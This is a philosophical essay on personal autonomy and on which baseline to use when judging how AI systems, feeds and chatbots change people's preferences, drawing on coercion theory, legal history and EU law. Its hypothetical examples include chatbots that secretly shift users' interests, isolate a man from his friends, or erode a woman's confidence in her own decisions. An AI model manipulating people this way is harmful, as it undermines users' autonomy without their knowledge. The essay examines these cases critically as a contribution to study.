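Alfred Mele's best-known example, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, concerns two philosophers. Ann works extremely long hours and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but she has thought carefully about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth now loves the long hours too, and can reflect on and endorse her values just as well as Ann can.

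Weimer calls people like this psychological twins. If autonomy depends only on a person's present state of mind, the twins must be equally autonomous, and Frankfurt appears to accept this. Others have looked for a hidden difference, such as Beth being unable to examine the values the brainwashers gave her. Weimer answers that the brainwashers could leave her powers of reflection intact and make the new values so central that she uses them to judge everything else.

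Christman's newer test may not separate the twins either, because how each responds to her history depends on her present state of mind. Identical people can still respond differently to different facts, and Beth might be horrified to learn what the dean did, as Ann presumably would be if she heard the same thing about herself. But thorough brainwashers could also make Beth indifferent to where her values came from, and then she would pass.

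Mele's account applies to the history itself. As Weimer reports it, a person does not autonomously possess a value if she is compelled to have it, and one way to be compelled combines two conditions:

1. she came to have the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values rationally; and
2. as a result, she is practically unable to shed it.

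A person is practically unable to shed a value if her psychology prevents her from creating the conditions that would let her give it up, and those conditions will not arise on their own. Mele makes exceptions for a person who arranged the bypassing herself, and for one who has or had other attitudes that would support the value, unless those attitudes came from the same sort of bypassing.

Under this account, Beth's endorsement doesn't make her devotion to work autonomous, and explaining why doesn't require higher-order desires. The verdict also doesn't depend on what she would otherwise have come to want. Suppose a bereavement later that year would have made her equally devoted to work. The induced shift, measured at the end of the year, would be zero, but the dean would still have bypassed her judgment. An investigator could establish that bypassing from the brainwashers' records without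 estimating how Beth's life would otherwise have gone.

The word "bypass" is harder to apply to ordinary products. An article that persuades a reader through argument engages her judgment, and a drug does not. A feed falls in between, because she thinks about each post but has no part in deciding which posts reach her. If any hidden selection counts as bypassing her judgment, then newspapers do it too. But if hidden selection never counts, even the most powerful feed passes the test as long as a person can think about each item. The line must be drawn somewhere, and a feed's critic and its owner will want to draw it in different places.

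Mele's test is also lenient, because a change fails only if it meets both conditions. If a chatbot secretly shifted a man's interests by 30 points, the change would pass as long as he could drop the new interests when he chose. On X, opinions did not revert when researchers switched the algorithm off, but this doesn't show that participants were unable to change them, because nobody had asked them to try.

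Being able to revise a value matters even if the person acquired it autonomously. Mele imagines an addiction specialist, Alice, who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin to experience addiction directly. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and finds that she can't stop. She no longer possesses her desire for heroin autonomously, although she developed it that way. Weimer adds the case of an addict who could easily quit if she decided to, but whose addiction keeps her from ever considering the matter rationally. He concludes that a person must be able both to recognise when new evidence warrants a change and to make that change.

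This requirement is useful for studying chatbots. Researchers could give a man who relies on a companion chatbot good evidence that it is cutting him off from his friends, and see whether he takes it in and can act on it. They would not need a comparison group of similar men who had never used one. They would still be testing a counterfactual about how he would respond to reasons, but they can bring it about by giving him those reasons. They would also have to decide what counts as a good reason for him to reconsider, which Weimer treats as an objective matter that the man can't settle for himself.

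### Adding values or social conditions

All of these theories could count a person as autonomous in wanting almost anything. A woman might reflect carefully, without manipulation, and choose a life in which her husband makes every decision. Natalie Stoljar, Marina Oshana and Paul Benson have each argued for a substantive account, in which autonomy requires more than a good procedure.

Stoljar focuses on the content of the norms behind a preference. She defends the intuition that a woman is not autonomous when she acts on preferences that oppressive norms of femininity have given her, however well she has reflected. Oshana focuses on social relations and holds that someone who lives under another person's control lacks self-government, even if she chose to live that way and likes it. Benson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, requires that a person have enough self-worth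 to trust her own ability to make decisions and answer for them.

These conditions can detect harms that both a baseline and a test of endorsement would miss. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman that she is hopeless at making decisions. She still wants the same job, friends and holidays, so those preferences have not changed, and she is content to let the chatbot choose for her. Benson's condition gives a reason to worry about her lost confidence, and Oshana's gives a reason to worry about the control that the company behind the chatbot has over her life.

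A theory with such conditions is no longer neutral between ways of life. If a nun can't be autonomous under a vow of obedience, the theory rules out a way of life that many people choose freely and rationally, and people who disagree about the value of convent life will also disagree about who is autonomous. Defenders reply that a wholly neutral procedure couldn't explain why people value autonomy, and that a modest set of values can be acceptable if reasonable people with different outlooks could agree on it. Benson's condition seems more likely to win such agreement than Stoljar's, since few people think a good life requires distrust of one's own mind.

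Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, offers a compromise under which a person may choose deference, or even submission, if she authorises it while competent, either when it begins or as it continues. This would protect the nun, but it also makes the verdict depend on when she authorised it, and her earlier and later selves may disagree.

### Asking the later self

Kanwal and Tran build endorsement over time into their constraints on AI systems. They call it reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole path of an interaction and θ_T the person's preferences at its end. A policy is admissible only if

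D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl,

where D_refl is the person's dissatisfaction with the path, judged by her final preferences, and ε_refl is the amount the designers will tolerate. The purpose is to allow for experiences that are unpleasant at the time but welcome afterwards, such as a hard course of study, and to exclude those that people enjoy and later regret.

Dissatisfaction in this formula depends on a comparison with something that didn't happen, although nothing in the formula looks like a baseline. They explain that dissatisfaction is high when the final self would prefer "a readily available revision" of the path. They leave the exact measure open, so suppose it is the gap between the final self's score for the path she took and her score for the best available revision. She scores her actual path at 60. If the best available revision is one in which the system sent fewer notifications,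 and she scores it at 66, her dissatisfaction is 6. If only smaller changes are available, and she scores the best of them at 63, it is 3. With a tolerance of 5, the same system fails in the first case and passes in the second, so choosing which revisions count as available now plays the role that choosing a baseline did.

Kanwal and Tran also define a path to include the person's preferences and beliefs at every step, along with events in the world. To describe a version of the last two years with fewer notifications, a designer must therefore say how the person's preferences would have developed. If the person is judging that development too, the designer has to estimate an alternative preference trajectory after all, unless the revision is so small or so late that the person's preferences would have been much the same.

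The result also depends on when endorsement is assessed. A teenager may resent a strict tutor at sixteen and be grateful at thirty. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention requiring endorsement over a longer period as an alternative. A longer period reduces the influence of a passing mood, but it also gives the system more time to win the person over.

Bob, who approves of his conversion to conspiracy theories, could satisfy this constraint perfectly. Kanwal and Tran also propose an influence budget, which would limit how far the system could move him, and an epistemic integrity constraint, which requires that errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. Epistemic integrity would probably rule out Bob's conversion without a baseline for his preferences, although it requires a standard of factual error. It would not help with a system that used accurate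 information to change what someone cares about.

Approval after a change can still be evidence that the change was beneficial, depending on the process that produced the approval. Suppose 90% of people who benefit from a kind of change approve of it afterwards, and so do 30% of those it harms. If benefit and harm were equally likely initially, one person's approval raises the odds of benefit to three to one. If the process makes 95% of people approve whether it helped or harmed them, their approval doesn't change the odds. Brainwashing is presumably close to the second case and most education to the first. Researchers would need a measure of benefit other than approval to learn which case describes a chatbot.

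### When the selves disagree

The earlier self may not know enough to judge a change in her preferences, even though the influence has not yet affected her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a first child. The experience teaches a person something she couldn't have learned in any other way, and it may also change what matters most to her. She therefore can't work out beforehand how much she will value the result, at least not by imagining it. Paul suggests that people can instead choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become.

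This supports a limited role for the earlier self. She can agree to be changed without being able to endorse the preferences she will end up with. Mele's Alice did roughly this when she took up heroin to learn about addiction. Her case also shows why agreeing at the start is not enough, because by the time she discovered a good reason to stop, she couldn't.

Pettigrew's proposal for weighing past, present and future selves, from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives neither the earlier nor the later self the final word. It values an option by a weighted sum of their scores:

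V = w_past · U_past + w_present · U_present + w_future · U_future.

In an invented example, a woman is deciding whether to accept an AI running coach that would turn her into someone who lives for running. Each of her selves scores the two options out of 10.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the coach | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Decline | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, accepting scores 5.4 and declining scores 6, so she should decline. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, accepting scores 7.4, so she should accept. Someone has to choose the weights. It is also doubtful, as with Bob, that a point means the same to each self.

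The bottom right-hand figure is the score given by the self she will become if she declines. Suppose she would otherwise grow bored with her present life, so that this self scores it at 3 instead of 6. With the first set of weights, declining then scores only 5.1, so she should accept. Her decision now depends on how her preferences would develop without the coach, which is the no-intervention baseline again.

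If only the earlier self's endorsement counted, nobody could benefit from a change she hadn't foreseen. If only the later self's counted, a company could pass the test by changing people thoroughly enough. Requiring both endorsements protects Bob but rules out many changes that people are glad of. None of these rules seems right for every case. A more promising rule gives less weight to whichever self was badly placed to judge, because she lacked relevant experience or because the influence made her approval almost certain. This rule requires evidence about how the change happened, and it leaves some conflicts unresolved, such as when an informed woman dreads becoming religious but is grateful once she is an equally informed believer.

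### Whether a company is responsible

Endorsement tests have the least need for a baseline when they assess how one person now regards her own wants. A man who wishes he didn't scroll every night has a problem whatever caused it. But a regulator who wants to act against a company needs to know the cause. Suppose 20% of an app's users disown their habit. If 18% of comparable people who use something else disown theirs, the app may account for only 2 of those 20 percentage points. The regulator therefore still needs a baseline, but for how many people would disown their wants without the app rather than for what they would want.

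Even then, the difference may understate the company's responsibility. Frankfurt argued that an addict and the man who addicted him could both be fully responsible. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the same light. Frankfurt holds each person fully responsible, even though the light would have come on without him. The makers of assistant A and its rival are in a similar position. But we can blame the two people only because we know the room would have been dark if nobody had touched either switch. To blame the makers in the same way, we would need to know where the woman would have ended up without any of the assistants.

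## Whether choosing a baseline is a value judgment

When an auditor reports that a feed has moved its users 15 points from their "natural preferences", a critic may object that this apparent measurement rests on a moral choice. The word "natural" suggests that people's preferences ought to have developed as they would have without the feed, and the auditor's data don't show that. If the critic is right, a company or a regulator could win an argument about which kinds of influence are acceptable just by choosing the comparison group.

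### The charge, step by step

The critic's argument runs as follows:

1. A score for deviation from natural preferences is the distance between people's preferences and a baseline.
2. Several baselines are available, and they give different scores.
3. The facts about the users and the system don't single out one baseline.
4. So whoever computes the score chooses a baseline on other grounds.
5. Those grounds are moral, because they concern which influences on a person are legitimate.
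6. So the score presents a moral choice as a measurement.

Few people would deny that the choice of baseline affects the scores, since it changed even the ranking of assistants A and B. People disagree more about whether the facts single out one baseline. Someone who thinks influence just means the difference a system makes will say they do, because the baseline is whatever would have happened without the system, though that could mean that the system goes silent, that a rival replaces it, or that nobody has anything like it.

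Others accept that the facts don't settle which baseline to use, but deny that the choice must be made on moral grounds. A laboratory that picks random items for convenience has made no moral judgment, so not every score depends on one. But this defence doesn't justify calling the baseline "natural", since readers will assume the word means more than "convenient for the laboratory".

Carroll and colleagues accept something close to the critic's conclusion for systems that act on people's preferences. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every self the person could become. Deciding what the system should aim for then "entails a normative choice". If one policy is best for all of those selves, nobody has to choose between them. Similarly, if all the credible baselines lead to the same answer, the critic can't complain that the auditor's values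 decided it.

One can also accept that choosing a baseline is a moral judgment but deny that this stops the score from being a measurement. Older debates about coercion, property and harm help show when this reply works.

### The slave owner and the drug dealer

Philosophers of coercion have argued about baselines since Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he agrees, so we need a baseline to tell them apart. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that Nozick distinguished two baselines, what normally happens and what morality requires. A robber's demand of "your money or your life" is a threat on both, because people don't normally shoot someone for keeping his money, and they ought not to.

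In Nozick's best-known case, whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. An owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery.

When the moral and normal baselines differ, Nozick's rule is to use the course of events that the recipient prefers. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes his case of a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now says he will do so only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. If morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs at all, the addict is no worse off than he ought to be. Nozick still called the proposal a threat, because the addict prefers the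 normal course of events and the proposal is worse than that. The moral baseline applies in the slave case because the slave prefers it.

This rule can't settle disputes about preference change, because the influence changes the recipient's preferences. Bob prefers the course of events without the feed until the feed converts him to conspiracy theories, after which he prefers the one with it.

The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) describes a different baseline, proposed by Harry Frankfurt. When a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they normally would be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt therefore rejected the normal course of events as the baseline and used a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out what the person making the proposal contributes. This resembles the no-feed baseline and seems to require no moral judgment.

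However, we still have to decide how much to subtract. If we subtract the slave owner altogether, nobody beats the slave, so the owner's proposal is a threat. If we subtract only the proposal, the beating goes ahead as usual, so the proposal is an offer. A general rule of subtracting the whole person would make the dealer's new terms an offer, because without the dealer the addict has no dose. Anyone who is sure that both proposals are threats must subtract different amounts in the two cases, and will probably appeal to what the owner and the dealer have a right to do.

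Some philosophers conclude that coercion is a moral concept. On their view, as Kiener explains, "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" is not, because only the first is illegitimate. Their opponents find this circular, since if we call a proposal coercive because it is wrong, we can't then cite the coercion to explain why it is wrong. They prefer to say that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, just as a robber coerces his victim, and to ask separately whether the coercion is justified.

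Anyone scoring preference change faces the same choice. If the score measures distance from what ought to have happened, it can't be independent evidence that something wrong happened. Measuring distance from what would have happened avoids this problem, but an excellent teacher may then score as high as a propagandist.

### Treating the status quo as neutral

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained the Court's mistake in his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy". As Bernstein (2003) summarises it in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, the judges treated the market order created by the common law as part of nature and measured legislation against it. They therefore saw leaving people's existing entitlements alone as neutral and redistributing them as interference.

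Sunstein later extended this criticism to preferences. In his 1993 book *The Partial Constitution*, he rejected "status quo neutrality", which takes existing property, income and preferences as the baseline and treats any departure from them as partisan. In a critical review, *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Bennett praises the book's argument that law does much to shape people's preferences, so lawmakers can't start from preferences the law hasn't touched. A regulator who treats users' present tastes as neutral, and any change to them as interference, makes the mistake Sunstein attributed to the judges.

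Bernstein calls it demonstrably incorrect that the judges saw the common law as natural, that they sought to preserve a natural distribution of wealth, or that the Court abandoned *Lochner* because it had recognised such a mistake. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) concedes that his article was not legal history, but maintains that the Court used common-law baselines to question legislation. Whoever is right, the existence of an arrangement that people made doesn't by itself show that the arrangement is neutral.

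Rejecting the status quo as a baseline doesn't settle what should replace it. Sunstein says that a government needs a reason even for leaving things as they are, but Bennett complains that he never specifies what counts as one. Bennett also points out that Sunstein defends existing property rights on the grounds that people rely on them when they plan and invest. His defence seems good, and it shows that a status quo can be a principled baseline if someone gives a reason for it. For example, a woman who relies on a chronological feed for flood warnings has a fair complaint if the company reorders it, whether or not chronological order is natural.

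According to Bennett, Sunstein sometimes stretches "status quo neutrality" to cover almost any common belief he disagrees with. Critics of preference scores could make the same mistake. Saying only that a score rests on some value judgment isn't very informative. A useful criticism identifies the judgment and shows how rejecting it would change the score.

Concluding that every arrangement is equally loaded also risks leaving us unable to tell which ones are objectionable. The legal scholar Robert Hale argued in 1923 that private property is coercive, because the state forcibly excludes everyone but the owner. *Are Markets Coercive?* objects that, by the same reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it. A concept that covers both robbery and refusing to donate a kidney can't help anyone decide what to object to. Kanwal and Tran say that systems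 which structure interaction "are never neutral". That is true of a library catalogue as well as of a feed designed to make people anxious. To tell the two apart, we still need to know how much difference each makes, relative to what baseline, and whether that difference is bad.

### Norms in judgments of cause and harm

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) give reasons to doubt that the ordinary idea of a cause contains a neutral baseline. In *Cause and Norm*, they propose that norms affect which alternatives people consider relevant, and that people use those alternatives to decide what caused what. Their idea of a norm combines what usually happens with what ought to happen.

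The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both regularly do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and has none left. Participants were more inclined to say that the professor had caused the problem, although each had taken one pen. On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, people readily imagine the professor following the rule, but have less reason to imagine the assistant leaving a pen she was allowed to take.

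*Two types of typicality* reports further studies of the pen case and disputes the usual view of how much people's causal judgments depend on what is typical. It argues that this view still relies too much on a purely descriptive idea of causation, and favours a view that ties these judgments to responsibility. If that is right, people who say that an app "caused" teenagers to change their minds may already be partly blaming the app.

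These findings are about how people judge causes, and they don't show that every causal claim is a moral one. Once a researcher has named both the treatment and the control, as Holland's definition requires, the difference in outcomes between them doesn't depend on anyone's norms. But the findings may explain why one control seems obvious. Someone who sees the ranking algorithm as outside interference will imagine the feed without it, and may never think of removing the newspaper that posts forty times a day.

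Norms are harder to keep out of judgments about harm. On a simple counterfactual account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Ben Bradley raised a problem for this account with a story in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had handed them over, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by keeping them. Most people would say Batman only failed to do Robin a favour.

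Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with such cases by comparing the outcome with a default level of well-being. If Robin's default is to have no golf clubs, Batman has not harmed him. But if Batman had promised him the clubs, it would be reasonable to set the default higher, and breaking the promise could then count as harm. Robin lacks the clubs either way, so the promise, a moral fact, justifies the higher default. Similarly, if a company stops showing a woman her friends' posts, whether it has harmed her or only withdrawn a favour depends partly on what it had led her to expect.

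### Measurements with values in their definitions

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova offers a way to treat some measurements as both value-dependent and objective. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she calls an empirical claim mixed if it is about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers can test the claim "commuting reduces well-being", but only after deciding what counts as well-being, which is partly a judgment about what is good for people.

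Alexandrova warns that researchers who make such claims may overlook the value judgment or impose it on people who don't share it. She doesn't think scientists should avoid mixed claims altogether, because they would then have little to say about topics like health and well-being. She asks them to make the value judgments explicit, check whether the result holds when people disagree about those judgments, and consult the people concerned. A mixed claim can then be objective in the sense that it has survived a fair public procedure.

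Some preference scores are mixed and others are not:

| Claim | Value judgment in the definition |
|---|---|
| The feed raised users' interest in politics by 15 points compared with no feed | None in the baseline |
| The feed moved users 15 points from their natural preferences | Perhaps, depending on what "natural" means |
| The feed distorted users' preferences by 15 points | Yes, since only some changes count as distortions |

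All three claims could come from the same experiment. An auditor who wants to report the second claim could follow Alexandrova's procedure. She would first explain that "natural" means "without the feed", and that she treats friends and television as background because the company isn't responsible for them. She would then repeat the analysis with other baselines to see whether her conclusion holds. If it doesn't, she would ask users, and perhaps the people around them, which comparison matters to them.

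She can also delete "natural" and report the first claim instead. Her readers would lose very little, because the word added only an unexplained suggestion that the change was suspect. Researchers on well-being usually lack this option, because "well-being" has no value-free substitute that means the same thing. If she deletes "distorted", however, she no longer answers the question her readers most want answered, so it may be better to keep that word and defend the judgment behind it.

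Consulting people is the weakest part of this procedure when it is applied to preferences. Patients can help researchers decide what a good quality of life includes, even though illness may have changed their views. But if a feed has led its users to regard constant political news as normal, it has also influenced their opinion about which baseline to use. The auditor could also consult non-users and former users, though all of them will have been influenced by something.

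### How far a purpose settles the choice

The best defence of baselines is that they help us answer questions, and the question often determines which baseline to use. If a hospital wants to know whether a new drug works better than its current one, it should compare the two drugs, because comparing the new drug with a sugar pill would answer a different question. Similarly, an auditor who wants to detect one product's effect should compare its users with similar people who have everything except that product. The auditor's purpose is a reason to choose this baseline that doesn't presuppose the product is harmful, so the baseline is principled relative to that purpose.

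Philosophers of coercion have moved in this direction too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer defends a moral baseline but also thinks that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue. Kiener gives an example in which someone threatens to break a man's window unless he kills another person. The threat can count as coercion if we want to know whether it wrongs the man, but not if we want to know whether he has an excuse for killing.

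A purpose can be too vague to determine which baseline to use. Two auditors could both set out to measure assistant A's effect, and one could report the 2-point shift relative to a rival while the other reported the 15-point shift relative to having no such assistant.

They can fix this by stating the purpose more precisely, for instance as helping someone decide whether to give up such assistants. But a purpose this precise almost determines the baseline, so much of the choice of baseline becomes a choice between purposes. The critic can fairly say that this choice involves values, because someone has to decide whose question deserves an answer.

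That is a weaker charge than the original one. A researcher may study childhood cancer because she cares about children, but the size of a tumour doesn't depend on how much she cares. Similarly, the 15-point figure isn't a moral claim just because a parent wanted to know it. The danger is that somebody will use the answer to one question to answer another. For instance, the company could use the 2-point figure to advertise that its assistant barely changes what people want.

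Other purposes have moral content from the start. If a regulator wants to find companies that influence people more than they should, even a precise specification of rivals and time periods won't determine how much influence is too much. The regulator needs a view about what users are entitled to, such as the feed they signed up for. Farquhar and colleagues' request for a "trustworthy" default policy is similar, since a designer must decide what kind of influence to trust before looking for a policy that provides it.

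### The average consumer in European law

Lawmakers have had to write down benchmarks of this kind, and those in European law are openly value-laden. Under the general test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it is likely to "materially distort" the average consumer's economic behaviour and falls short of professional diligence, roughly the skill and care that honest traders owe their customers. A trader materially distorts a consumer's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, and so causing a purchase or other transaction that she would not have made otherwise.

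In the directive, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The preamble says that this "is not a statistical test", and leaves national courts to judge how such a person would typically react. If a survey found that 60% of shoppers misread a label, a court could treat that as useful evidence and still hold that a reasonably careful shopper would have read it properly. The benchmark therefore depends partly on how consumers behave and partly on how the law may expect them to behave.

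Courts can adjust the average-consumer benchmark. When a trader could foresee that a practice would affect an identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the court considers an average member of that group. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. This makes the benchmark more realistic than the flawless chooser some behavioural economists use, but judges still have to decide which weaknesses a trader may take advantage of.

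The EU's AI Act (2024) borrows much of this language. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A neighbouring provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these prohibitions, which don't bind the courts, connect material distortion with the consumer directive and distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion.

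The words "would not have otherwise taken" require a factual baseline, but departing from that baseline is not enough to break the rule. A system does not break it by changing someone's decision with accurate information. It also does not break it by making her choose a different brand of soap, because the harm is too small. The value judgments are in the standards for technique, impairment and harm, where lawyers can argue about them openly.

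This separation is a useful model for preference scores, although the AI Act protects decisions and doesn't mention preferences as such. Suppose a feed gradually makes a man care less about his friends, without deceiving him or using any hidden technique. The change might matter more to him than a bad purchase would, but the prohibition would probably not apply. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Sunstein would call this a status quo baseline. It has a practical justification, because businesses need to know what they may do, but the baseline for AI systems is then a world already full of advertising.

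### When every baseline agrees

If no baseline suits every purpose, an auditor can report the results under several. This lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of baseline and makes it harder for a company to hide an unfavourable comparison. But the auditor still has to decide which baselines to include, and each may require its own experiment. A reader given several figures without explanation may also quote only the one that suits her. The report is more useful if it states which question each figure answers. Averaging the figures would be worse than reporting none, because the average would answer none of those questions and would obscure the choice of weights.

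A regulator who needs a yes or no might flag a system only if it exceeds the threshold under every baseline. This rule seems cautious, since a company can't be flagged because of a single disputed baseline. The table applies the rule to three invented products, with a threshold of 10 points in either direction.

| Product and what it affects | Shift from frozen preferences | Shift from no such product | Shift from a rival product | Flagged? |
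|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant: interest in buying clothes | +14 | +12 | +1 | No |
| Job site: women's interest in engineering | 0 | −2 | −1 | No |
| Therapy chatbot: fear of flying | −60 | −55 | −20 | Yes |

The rule clears the shopping assistant because its rival does much the same thing. One baseline close to a product's own result is enough to clear the product, and adding baselines can never cause it to be flagged. A company therefore has a reason to propose as many baselines as possible. The vetoes in Carroll and colleagues' test of unambiguous desirability work similarly, but they block a system from acting rather than blocking the regulator.

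The job site case involves a different kind of failure. Suppose the site shows women few engineering jobs, as its rivals and the local employers have always done. Women's interest was low before they joined, and it stays low, so a comparison with any of the three baselines shows no problem. If the site had shown women the same jobs as men, their interest might have risen by 30 points. The regulator needs a moralised baseline to detect this effect, one in which the site treats women and men equally. A regulator who can use only factual baselines will miss any harm that consists in keeping people where an injustice has put them.

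The rule flags only the product that most people would want to keep. Agreement between baselines is strong evidence that a system has a large effect, and a reasonable ground for closer scrutiny. But a regulator who treated that agreement as a finding of harm would punish successful therapy.

The regulator could instead flag any product that looks extreme against at least one baseline. That would catch the shopping assistant, and also the job site if the list of baselines included equal treatment. But it would also catch many harmless products, since somebody can usually find a baseline against which a product looks extreme.

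### Letting people choose their own baseline

Another practical answer is to let the people affected choose the baseline. A user might ask a company to compare her with how she would be if she saw only posts from accounts she chose. Her choice is a reason to use that baseline, one that the company ought to respect and that doesn't depend on the auditor's values. Different users could choose different baselines, just as patients weigh side effects differently.

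Letting users choose the baseline works best for advice to individuals. A regulator can't compare two companies' scores if one company's users choose frozen preferences as the baseline and the other's choose a chronological feed. The companies could also steer the choice by listing a favourable baseline first or preselecting it. A regulator could reduce both problems by using one baseline for official comparisons and letting users add their own.

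The timing of the choice matters too. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If she chose the baseline when she made the first request, she might judge the assistant by how well it keeps her to her plan, but later she might prefer a comparison with what she would be eating without an assistant. Asking her to choose a baseline before she starts using the assistant, and again later, would show whether her view has changed, but not which choice should count.

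One person's choice can't settle which baseline to use when a system affects other people. If a man's feed makes him hostile to his neighbours, they have an interest in how the auditor measures the change, even if they have never opened the app. He can decide which changes in himself he minds, but he has no special authority over what his neighbours may complain about.
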